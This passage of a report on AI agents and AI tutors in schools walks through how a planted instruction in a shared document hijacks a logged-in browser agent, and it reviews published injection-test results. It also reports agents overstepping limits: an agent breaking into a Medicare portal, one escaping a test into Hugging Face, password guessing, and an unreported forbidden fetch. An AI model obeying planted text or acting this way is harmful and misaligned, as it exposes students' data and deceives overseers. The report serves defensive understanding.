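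A missing label wouldn't prove that no agent was used, because an agent from a company that hadn't joined the labeling scheme would look like any other user. Perplexity's privacy objection is weaker. The student has already logged in, so the school knows who they are, and the label needs to show only that software is acting for them. That could still expose a student who relies on an agent because of a disability, but a school can handle this as it handles other accommodations.

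Watkins labels each assignment with the AI use he allows, and has been exploring ways to address the same instructions to agents. The labels help students, who often forget a policy they read in the first week, but are less reliable for agents because developers are trying to stop agents from obeying instructions they find on web pages.

The learning management system could try to block agents without help from AI companies, as Foothill's faculty proposed. Limiting access tokens is worthwhile, and California Virtual Campus recommends removing them from student accounts unless a student needs one. But this stops only scripts that connect directly to Canvas, and agents in an ordinary browser remain hard to identify. Instructure and Blackboard have a commercial interest in saying the problem isn't theirs to solve, but their technical explanation is convincing. It is less clear why Instructure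 wouldn't commit to adding a block if AI companies began labelling their agents.

Many schools, unlike most colleges, manage the laptops that students use, so they can restrict browser agents on them. Anthology, then Blackboard's parent company, said that an institution could truly prevent agent use only where it controls the whole network or the device, and suggested that schools might try this. An administrator can stop students from installing other browsers and extensions, and can use Chrome's policies to limit Google's own agent. During a test, a lockdown browser can keep students on the test page.

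School restrictions on browser agents work well in a classroom but badly at home, where students can switch to their own devices. A school could require a managed laptop for graded work, but the family would then have to accept school software in the evenings, and the student could still copy answers from a phone.

Teachers can supervise assessment without any company's cooperation, by watching students write or asking them to explain their work. The University of Missouri System suggests paper tests and in-class assignments. For online work, it proposes that students record explanations of under five minutes on how they approached a task. Mills cautions that AI can now generate audio and video too, so a live conversation is safer.

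Christian Kästner teaches a software course of 100 to 170 students. In *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework assignments* (2026), he describes how agents became able to do every assignment he set. He no longer uses work done at home to test understanding, and instead relies on exams, conversations with teaching assistants and a video demonstration. He admits that some of these changes go against the evidence on good teaching.

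Supervision has drawbacks in schools too. Talking to each of 120 students for five minutes takes a teacher ten hours, and most schoolteachers have no assistants to share the work. Exams also suit some students better than others, and they can't easily replace a long essay or a research project. But schools can move to supervised work more easily than online colleges, because their students already attend in person. For colleges, California Virtual Campus warns that a return to in-person exams would hurt working adults and students with disabilities.

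Teachers don't have to supervise all coursework. A professor at Brown caught cheating by comparing midterm results with those of in-person finals, according to This Week in Startups' *AI Agents Cheating on College Tests* (2026). A history teacher could similarly set an essay on the causes of a war as homework, give it little weight in the grade, and ask students to write one paragraph on the same question in class. A poor paragraph wouldn't prove that an agent wrote the essay, since the student may have been nervous or had a bad day, but it would show the teacher who needs help with the topic.

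## Agents that are tricked or that exceed their instructions

An agent can do something the student never wanted, either because someone planted an instruction in a page or file it reads (prompt injection) or because it goes too far on its own while trying to finish its task. Both are dangerous when the agent has the student's login, but they call for partly different safeguards.

### A planted instruction in a shared document

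Suppose a history class keeps notes on the causes of the First World War in a shared document that anyone with the link can edit. Someone adds a line addressed to AI agents, in white text on a white background. A student then asks a browser agent, logged in to their school account, to turn the notes into an essay plan.

When the agent opens the document, the document's text is added to the model's input along with the student's request. If the agent reads pages as text, the planted white line looks like any other line. The software can label which words came from the student and which came from the document, but the labels don't prevent the model from following instructions in the document. If the model treats the planted line as part of its task, its next tool call carries out that instruction. The school's site then processes the call as a normal request from a logged-in student.

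An attacker can trick a student's agent without knowing the student's password or name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, a report on how the company tested the model, points out that one text planted in a public page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. In a school, one worksheet may reach every class in the year, so text planted in it could compromise many students' agents.

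The agent's tools and logins determine what the attacker can get. Anthropic warns that an attacker who gains influence over a browser agent can exploit the actions the agent can take, such as downloading files.

| Within the agent's reach | What a planted instruction could make it do | Design choice that limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Forward messages to a stranger, or write to a teacher as the student | No email access, or drafts that only the student can send |
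| Grades and feedback | Copy marks and comments into a message or web form | Access to one assignment, with the gradebook closed |
| Classmates' names and drafts | Pass on data about people who never used the agent | Access only to files the student picks for this task |
| The student's own files | Delete them, alter them or share them publicly | Read-only copies |

Email is probably the worst of these to lose, because many sites send password-reset links and one-time codes there. Someone who controls the inbox for a few minutes may be able to get into other accounts.

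An agent without an email tool can still leak data through its browser. When a browser requests a page, the address can contain data, so an agent that opens a link may be sending a classmate's name to whoever runs that site. Limiting what the agent can read is therefore more dependable than limiting what it can send.

Some attacks mislead the student rather than steal data. A planted line of text might make the agent put a false date in the essay plan or tell the student to log in again at a fake page. These attacks can also work on a system that only answers questions about an uploaded file, though the student has a chance to notice before anything else happens.

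### What the tests found

Anthropic published a detailed browser test in the July 2026 card for Opus 5. The agent is certain to encounter an attack in each of the test's 129 simulated tasks. Professional testers get ten attempts per task, and a program checks whether each attack worked. Anthropic ran its models without safeguards and then with "auto mode", which screens incoming text for planted instructions and separately blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

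| Claude model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Tasks with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

These figures are for models that reason at length before acting. The safeguards stopped nearly everything, whichever model was used. Without them, Mythos 5 did far worse than the less capable Sonnet 5, so greater capability didn't make the models safer.

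Attacks could still succeed where this table shows a zero. By the usual statistical method, no failures in 129 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.8% on new tasks of the same kind. In its September card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says testers first developed its browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then reused them. If that was already the practice in July, the attacks weren't tailored to Opus 5.

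The September card shows how much the attacker's strength can matter. In coding tasks, without screening for planted instructions, an automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. A stronger version, trained for longer, succeeded in 90.93%, and screening the incoming text cut that to 18.21%. In both runs, other filters could pass requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the figures don't describe Opus 5 alone, but Anthropic reports that the stronger attacker also beat Opus 5 itself. Anthropic considers the test with the stronger attacker harsher than real life because the attacker practised on the same 40 tasks and got 200 attempts at each. That seems fair, and the test covered coding rather than browsing, but the results show that a low success rate depends on the attacks used as well as on the model.

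The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark that allows some comparison between developers. It built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute and others, using attacks submitted in public competitions. The tasks cover coding, tool use and controlling a computer through its screen. In September, an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against the most resistant model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most of the other companies' models, the chance was between 24% and 53%. The chance against Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, probably because Gray Swan had added newer attacks.

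Other researchers have got both much worse and much better results than Anthropic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at Perplexity, the maker of Comet, and two American universities, based the tests in *BrowseSafe++* on planted instructions that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites over the previous year. The test pages include forums and shared documents, much like the history notes. The researchers gave each of seven models 1,024 tasks in a closed test system. They first tried each planted instruction exactly as they had found it. If it failed, other AI models studied what the agent had done and rewrote the instruction, for up to 64 attempts in total.

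The original attack instructions worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. The rewritten instructions worked on 30.66% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65.23% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five models. The tests did not include Comet itself.

Sonnet 5's 30.66% and the 0.93% in Anthropic's test count different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of attempts that worked, while Chen and colleagues count a task as lost if any of the 64 attempts works. Counted by task, Anthropic's figure for Sonnet 5 is 9 out of 129, or 7%. Chen and colleagues also separate attacks that only corrupt the agent's answer from attacks that make it change something, such as a file or a message. Against Sonnet 5, 40.57% of the first kind worked, but only 7.90% of the second. This suggests that a student is more likely to get a spoiled essay plan than to have a file stolen. The two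 tests differ too much for the closeness of 7% and 7.90% to mean a lot, but it suggests that their results are less far apart than they first appear.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports the most reassuring result. None of 140 multi-step browser attacks worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which puts the true success rate below about 2.6% with 95% confidence. Saban wrote the attacks by hand and argues that the alarming rates in other papers come mostly from computer-optimised text, often used against models that have since been retired. In coding, however, handwritten attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time.

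These results are reasonably consistent. Today's better models usually ignore an instruction that someone writes once and leaves on a page, but many still follow instructions from an attacker who can practise on them. A classmate who adds a prank to the history notes is making a single, untested attempt, whereas a criminal who wants access to school accounts can buy the same agent the students use and practise on it for as long as they like.

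The published results are also least complete for the agents that school students can use. Anthropic's figures describe a product that under-18s aren't allowed to use. Teenagers can use OpenAI's Work agent, but VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 had only one section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against connected apps. In Gray Swan's July results, 20.0% of attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that OpenAI launched alongside Work. That figure is for the model, and the finished product may have further protection.

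### Why filters don't settle it

A company can use a separate filter to check pages for planted instructions before the agent reads them, but the filter also has to let harmless pages through. Chen and colleagues tested general-purpose models as filters, and GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score but wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Their own small detector wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40%, depending on whether it was given a page's code, its plain text or an outline of its buttons and headings. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a student whose agent opens 20 harmless pages for an essay would get one false alarm on average.

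School pages may be especially difficult for agents because they consist largely of instructions. "Read both sources, then submit your answer" is a command in the middle of a web page, but it is also what the agent should be looking for.

A model can also recognise an attack and still obey it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model identified the page as an attack when Chen and colleagues asked it separately. This is a good reason to make the filter a separate program with the power to stop the agent.

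All of this is an improvement on 2025, when the first AI browsers made the problem widely known. The OECD's *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes how Comet followed hidden instructions and gave away a user's one-time password. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it warned that its safeguards wouldn't stop every attack, and in December 2025 it admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. At about the same time, Gray Swan found that very strong attacks got through Claude Opus 4.5, one of the better models then, 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and 63% of the time when allowed a hundred attempts, The Decoder reported.

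### From one agent to a whole district

In Anthropic's browser test, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its safeguards on. Anthropic said that even a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". One student might never notice a risk of that size, but it could affect some students in a district with thousands of them.

Suppose that 1% of hostile pages succeed, and that students' agents across a district meet 200 of them in a year. If each meeting is independent of the others, the chance that all 200 attacks fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

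1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

The district can expect two successful attacks on average. If a better agent cuts the attack success rate to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success falls to about 18%. At 3.7%, the rate for Opus 5 without safeguards, at least one success is almost certain.

Hostile pages exist outside laboratories. Chen and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on about 58,000 pages that the browser agent had visited. But they chose those pages from ones that software had already marked as suspicious, so a school can't use the count to estimate how often its students would meet one. Purely as an illustration, if one page in 5,000 were hostile, a district of 10,000 students whose agents each opened 100 pages a year would meet 200 hostile pages a year.

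The weaker assumption is that each agent resists or fails independently. A district tends to buy one product for everyone, and an attack that fools one copy will often fool the rest. Attacks can also work across different companies' models. Chen and colleagues eventually broke all seven models on 28% of their tasks, though they adapted the wording to each one. In the extreme case, 200 agents open the same poisoned worksheet and either all of them resist it or none do. The chance of any success is then only 1%, but a success would compromise 200 accounts on the same day. The average is still two compromised accounts, but the risk changes from a fairly regular small problem to a rare and very large one. A school's IT staff could probably handle two compromised accounts a year, but 200 at once might expose most of the school's data before anyone worked out what was happening.

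An attacker who targets one person is also more likely to succeed by trying repeatedly. A classmate with a grudge and access to the shared notes, for example, can try every day. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through the screen, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts worked was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

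### When there is no attacker

In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked one of their agents to study public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file on the server.

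The agent met an obstacle while looking for the information and tried another way to get it. Nobody had planted an instruction or told it to break in. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident is weak evidence about what ChatGPT would do for a student.

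The slow response is more relevant to schools. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and told the Australian agency on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email the next day. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the situation unacceptable and criticised the delay.

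By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes one disclosed in July, in which an agent escaped from a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests.

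The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents didn't involve students or schools, and nothing published about the others suggests that those did. The count of 19 can't be turned into a rate, because it depends on how hard a company looks for incidents and how much it chooses to publish, and a company that has published nothing may not have checked.

Smaller kinds of overreach are easier to imagine in a school. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that an early version was accidentally logged out of a service during a test and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. In another case, a nearly finished version fetched a web page by a method its instructions ruled out and didn't tell the user. Fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses included attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions.

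Suppose a history teacher has locked one of two readings until Monday, and on Saturday a student asks an agent to "get everything for the essay". The agent might guess the file's address or look for a copy in a classmate's folder. The school's records would show repeated attempts from the student's account to open a locked file. The student, who had only asked for help with homework, could then have to explain what looks like attempted hacking.

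### Safeguards, and what they ask of a child

Companies rely heavily on asking the user to approve consequential actions, which depends almost entirely on the child noticing something wrong. After a successful prompt injection, the approval request shows an action that looks plausible, such as sharing a document with "the study group". The student has to read the request, know who should have access, and care enough to stop. A student who has already approved many requests that evening probably won't.

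Even adults can find supervision tiresome. A journalist who tried Google's browser agent for Tech & Learning's *Auto Browse* found that watching it "really defeats the purpose" of using it. The test results above don't help to predict how well a 14-year-old would supervise an agent, because in the browser tests by Anthropic and by Chen and colleagues, software judged whether an attack had worked, and no child was asked to approve the agent's actions. A school that plans to rely on approval prompts should ask the supplier whether it has tested them with students of the right age, and what share of bad actions those students stopped.

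Approval also comes too late to prevent some leaks, because opening a link can be enough to leak data and an agent may not consider that consequential enough to ask first. Approval prompts would be more useful if they were less frequent and named the recipient and the exact files. A member of staff, rather than the student, could approve anything that leaves the school. This would be slow, but students rarely need an agent to email a stranger immediately.

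An administrator can set a list of permitted sites in advance, as Chrome's policies already allow for Google's agent, so this protection doesn't depend on the child noticing anything. Such lists work best as a limit on where data can go. If the agent can open only the school's site and a library database, a planted instruction can't make it send grades to an outside address. The agent can still be misused inside the permitted sites, for example by pasting the grades into the shared history notes, where the attacker can read them. Because those notes are on a permitted site, the list wouldn't have kept the agent away from the planted line. The list also blocks the open web, which an older student may need for research.

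An agent tricked by a prompt injection can steal much less if its browser isn't signed in to anything. Suppose a student pastes in an essay question, uploads the readings and has the agent search the web. The agent can't reach email, grades or classmates' work, so at worst it leaks what the student gave it and returns a bad plan. This protection doesn't depend on the student being alert, as long as the software makes it impossible to log in. Otherwise, the agent could ask the student to sign in "to continue", and the protection would end if the student agreed.

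Keeping an agent logged out does much less to stop it from exceeding its instructions. The Medicare agent was logged out and still got in without an account. To stop an agent like that, the supplier has to limit what the agent may try, by blocking password guessing or repeated requests to a page where it has been denied access.

Some jobs do need a login, such as listing the week's deadlines. For these, a school can give the agent its own account or access key, with fewer rights than the student has. The key might let the agent see assignments in one course but not open the gradebook or submit anything. Those limits would still apply if the agent were tricked, whatever the student had approved. The school could also cancel the key without locking the student out, and its records would show which actions were the agent's, which would have helped the student with the locked reading.

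Separate credentials limit the access that a school gives an agent, but they don't stop the agent from using passwords it finds. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agent used publicly exposed logins to get into accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Some students keep passwords in notes files, and an agent that can read the whole folder will find them. A school therefore has to restrict which files the agent can read as well as give it separate credentials.

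A supplier could also design the software to stop an agent from sending, sharing or submitting anything once it has opened something that other people can edit, such as the history notes. The restriction would last until the student starts a new task. This would be less convenient for the student, because the agent could no longer read the notes and email a summary to the group in one task. But the agent would also be unable to carry out the instruction planted in the notes, even if nobody had spotted it.

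Activity logs help a school find out what an agent did, but they don't prevent harm by themselves. The school needs this information after a breach because its legal duties depend on knowing whose data got out. If only the student can see the log, finding a problem depends on a child reading a list of page visits after the homework is done. If the school receives it, someone there needs the time and skill to read it. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach and still took almost two months to document it. Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, told Coker that organisations using agents should assume they can't see such behaviour either unless they monitor agents while they run. A school could start with automatic alarms for a few events, such as an agent opening the gradebook, sharing a file outside the school or failing to log in three times. The software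 should pause the agent when an alarm goes off, because staff may not be available to respond, for example on a Saturday night.

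## Randomised trials of AI tutors

An agent that resists attacks and follows its instructions may still be bad for learning. The best evidence on learning comes from randomised trials of AI tutors, in which researchers randomly choose which students, classes or teachers get the tutor. If enough students, classes or teachers take part, the groups start out similar, so a later difference in scores is probably due to the tutor. Researchers usually report this difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a student from the middle of a group to ahead of about 60% of it.

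Trials published in 2026 found a clear gain in Sierra Leone, a small one in Tennessee and a loss at an American university.

### Practice with AI, exams without it

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with Turkish high-school students. Some students practised maths with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, others used a version that gave only the kind of guidance a tutor would, and a comparison group had no AI. The researchers measured how well students solved problems with AI and how well they did on a later exam without it.

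According to Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), students with the plain chatbot solved more practice problems but then did worse on the exam. Axios reported in *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) that they scored below students who had never had AI. The guarded version avoided this harm, which is a weaker result than helping students learn more than they would from ordinary practice.

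A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have chosen the plain chatbot. Teachers can easily make the same mistake with homework, because correct answers look like learning even if the student didn't work them out.

### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that the company ran with Fab AI in 12 government-supported schools in late 2025. It covered 1,763 students aged 13 and over in 48 maths classes. Within each school and grade, half of the classes were randomly assigned to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons.

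The teacher began each Gemini lesson by setting out its aims. Students then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, starting from prompts the teacher had written, with one typing and the other taking notes. Afterwards the class discussed the work and the teacher summed up. Google had set up the accounts with only the Guided Learning mode, so students couldn't avoid its questions by switching to ordinary Gemini.

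The Gemini classes gained 0.258 SD more than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, set the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. This is an important safeguard when a company evaluates its own product.

Sixty-nine percent of students reached the planned 12 hours of Gemini use. Conversations in which students mainly wanted solutions accounted for about a quarter of messages in the first week, but only 5% over the whole trial. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages.

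The results differed greatly between grades. Eighth-graders gained about 0.35 SD, while seventh-graders lost about 0.08 SD. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in seventh grade, so the loss may partly reflect which classes happened to get Gemini. Even so, the average effect may not apply to a school's youngest students. Students who were already good at maths also gained more than weaker ones, which Google admits is the opposite of its aim.

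### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is an AI tutor from Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online exercises and videos. It has been available since 2023 and runs in a chat window beside the exercise a student is working on. The student can type a question or click a ready-made prompt, such as a request to check an answer. Khanmigo responds with hints and questions about that exercise, and Khan Academy designed it not to give the answer.

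Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy with Khanmigo over two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County. The students were behind in maths and already had remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, which schools scheduled daily but often cancelled or cut short. In each school, one or two of the three grades were randomly assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in these sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which included other practice software at least some of the time in 14 of the 18 schools.

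The students assigned to Khan Academy practised for about half an hour a week. They gained 0.06 SD a year more than the other students over the two years combined, and 0.08 SD more in the second year, when they practised more. The combined yearly figure is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the main estimate of the gain per term is.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, says he wants to "anchor on" a larger number from the same paper, 0.14 SD. That figure adjusts for students who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. In the second year, students in the assigned grades were in the sessions for 61% of their terms on average, and 0.084 divided by 0.61 is about 0.14. The adjustment is fair if students got no benefit from the programme after leaving it, but the result is too high if they still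 got some. The figure measures the combined effect of Khan Academy and Khanmigo.

Khanmigo itself probably contributed little, because students seldom used it. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercise records for 563 students in the second year. Although 96% of them wrote to Khanmigo at least once, the median student used it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

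| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers may be a sign of minimal effort, but students would also give many of them if the tutor kept prompting for the next number.

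The score gains also seem to come from practice. Students gained about 0.007 SD per hour on the site. In earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor, the gain per hour was about 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the most efficient classrooms. Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more, but the number of chats made no difference once the researchers controlled for skills mastered. This comparison isn't randomised, so it can't rule out some benefit from the tutor.

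Khan called Khanmigo a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo. Students also made little use of another AI tutoring programme. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which they averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

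### A course assistant at the University of Maryland

Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the University of Maryland had its AI assistant tested before offering it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then chose at random which of them would get the assistant for the term.

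The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and used course materials the instructor had selected. Instructors could set it to guide students towards an answer, but by default it explained things directly. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but this result is less certain. Recorded participation on the course site, including quizzes, discussion posts and assignment submissions, fell by 0.90 SD. The loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university as for other students.

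These effects are very large given how few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points to the researchers' own finding that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it. If the whole loss fell on those students, they would have lost an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. A loss that large, which would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, isn't believable.

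Either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades. Instructors may have taught differently because they knew the assistant was available. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could also account for part of the gap. The findings are therefore weak evidence that an AI tutor harms the students who use it. Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss them, but that goes a bit far, since the assignment was random.

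### Why the results differ

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI could do | Chat about maths, starting from the teacher's prompts | Chat about the exercise on screen | Answer questions from selected course materials |
| Withheld answers | Almost always | Yes, by design | Mostly not |
| Who decided when to use it | The teacher | The student | The student |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, usually with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
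| Effect | +0.26 SD in maths | +0.06 SD a year in maths | −0.37 SD in final grades |

The teacher's role is probably the most important difference. In Sierra Leone, the lesson consisted of talking to Gemini, while in Tennessee a teacher made sure that students practised, which they could do without writing to Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools where a maths tutor on WhatsApp, used in two school sessions a week, raised scores by about 0.36 SD. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 Indian boarding schools that all had access to Khan Academy, and they credit the gains to supervised support in school.

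Some designs may get students to use a tutor more willingly. Barshay describes Goblins, a maths site that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to during the 2025–26 school year. They could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, and half of them solved at least two problems a week. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. But nobody assigned them to practise more, so they may have scored higher because they were keener on maths.

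The plain chatbot in Bastani's experiment shows that more use isn't always better. The experiment is also the best evidence that withholding answers matters, because it compared two versions of the same model. Khanmigo also withheld answers, but this can't help much if students don't use it.

The Sierra Leone result is larger than an American school should expect, because Gemini was compared with ordinary classes whose maths scores barely changed between the two tests (by 0.007 SD). Students in the Gemini classes also got devices, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson structure, and any of these may have helped. Teachers reported that students rushed to class, but their excitement might not last two years.

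Poor teaching by the AI is a less likely explanation for the weak results. In *StudentBench* (2026), 2,383 people prepared for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. An hour with an AI tutor produced gains equivalent to an hour with a human tutor. But those participants had an hour set aside for tutoring, unlike a 12-year-old who has just got a fraction wrong and wants to move on.

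Maryland's result also contrasts with that of a larger college trial. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered about 7,200 students. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for problems in their own classes, such as a lack of guided practice outside lessons. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD, depending on whether the researchers analysed classes or individual students. Most of the courses were in applied science and technology, and the trial was too small to establish which tools worked best. Still, instructors who have built a tool for a particular class are more likely to make it part of the course than those who have only switched on a chatbot.

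### What the trials can tell schools about agents

None of the trials reviewed here, with school students or adults, tested an agent that moves between websites or acts outside the lesson. Most of the tutors only chatted. The Maryland assistant could also read course materials that the instructor chose. American Science's *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason* explains that the developers of Macro Buddy, a college tutor, switched off its internet access so that it would rely on the course's materials.

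Google and the maths company Eedi came closest to testing an agent that acts with approval. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* summarises their trial in five British secondary schools, in which the AI wrote messages to students and a human tutor reviewed them. Oreopoulos and Low add that a chat opened when a wrong answer revealed a misconception, and that students did at least as well as those tutored only by humans. This is encouraging for supervised AI, but an expert tutor, not a student, approved each message.

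One finding that does apply to agents is that help which replaces practice can lower students' performance once the help is gone. An agent that completes and submits an assignment replaces the practice entirely, so the student should learn no more than the students in Bastani's trial who used the plain chatbot, and quite possibly less. The size of the loss is unknown, as is whether it would be similar for history essays and maths problems.

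Most other claims about agents and learning are conjecture, including claims about whether students study more when an agent plans for them and whether they learn anything from a draft they approve. Researchers could test these claims by giving some classes an agent that only finds materials, some an agent that also writes drafts, and others no agent. At the end of term, every student would write an essay and plan a week's work without AI.

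### Friction and fading

Several researchers want designers to make educational agents less convenient on purpose. One way is friction, an obstacle that makes the student think before getting help, such as having to attempt a problem before seeing a hint. Another is fading, which means gradually withdrawing help as the student improves. In an example from Woollaston and colleagues, an agent suggests a structure for the early paragraphs of an essay but none for the last ones.

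Companies usually try to make agents fast and effortless, but students learn partly by recalling facts and working through difficult steps. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, connect this to research on "desirable difficulties", mental effort that feels unpleasant but helps people remember. Students often take that effort as a sign that they are learning badly, so they may prefer a tool that teaches them less.

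Favero and colleagues also analysed essays about AI by 49 students in Switzerland, with a median age of 17. In 39 of them, students linked reliance on AI to thinking less, and about half described AI behaviour that would support their thinking, such as asking questions. The essays are evidence that some students would accept AI that makes them do more of the thinking, but they don't show whether it helps them.

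Trials provide some evidence that friction helps. Bastani's guarded tutor avoided the harm that the plain chatbot caused. At Harvard, physics lecturers told their AI tutor to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to try first, according to The Hechinger Report. Oreopoulos and Low report that students learned roughly twice as much from it as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test taken immediately afterwards. But that trial compared a whole AI lesson with a class, so it can't isolate the effect of friction.

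In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) report a smaller experiment in the same Tennessee district. They found that AI help after a wrong answer made students more likely to get the next attempt right. Requiring students to get three answers in a row right didn't by itself improve scores on a later test. Combining this rule with AI help produced small and only marginally significant gains, mostly on material the students had practised.

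Delaying students' access to an AI tutor can harm their learning. In an experiment described in *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, students who could use an AI tutor throughout a study session scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to study alone first. The session lasted only 25 minutes, so any benefit from studying alone first may not have had time to appear. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that every delay helps. A student who doesn't understand the first page of a reading gains little from ten minutes alone with it, but asking the tutor about the confusing sentence might help at once.

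Friction can also drive students away. One Tennessee student told Khanmigo to give the answer because the exercise was already marked wrong and there was no point in trying again. At home, a student like that can open another chatbot or turn off Study Mode in ChatGPT. Friction therefore works best where a teacher has assigned the tool and is in the room, as in Sierra Leone.

There is less evidence for fading, since none of these trials compared a tutor that gradually withdrew its help with one that didn't. The closest result comes from a five-month online programming course, described by The Hechinger Report, in which an AI tutor adjusted the difficulty of the problems to each student. These students did better on the final exam than those who got a fixed sequence of problems. Harder problems keep students working at the limit of their ability, which is also the aim of fading, but the tutor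 may still give just as much help. Woollaston and colleagues admit that knowing when to withdraw support is difficult for human teachers as well as for AI.

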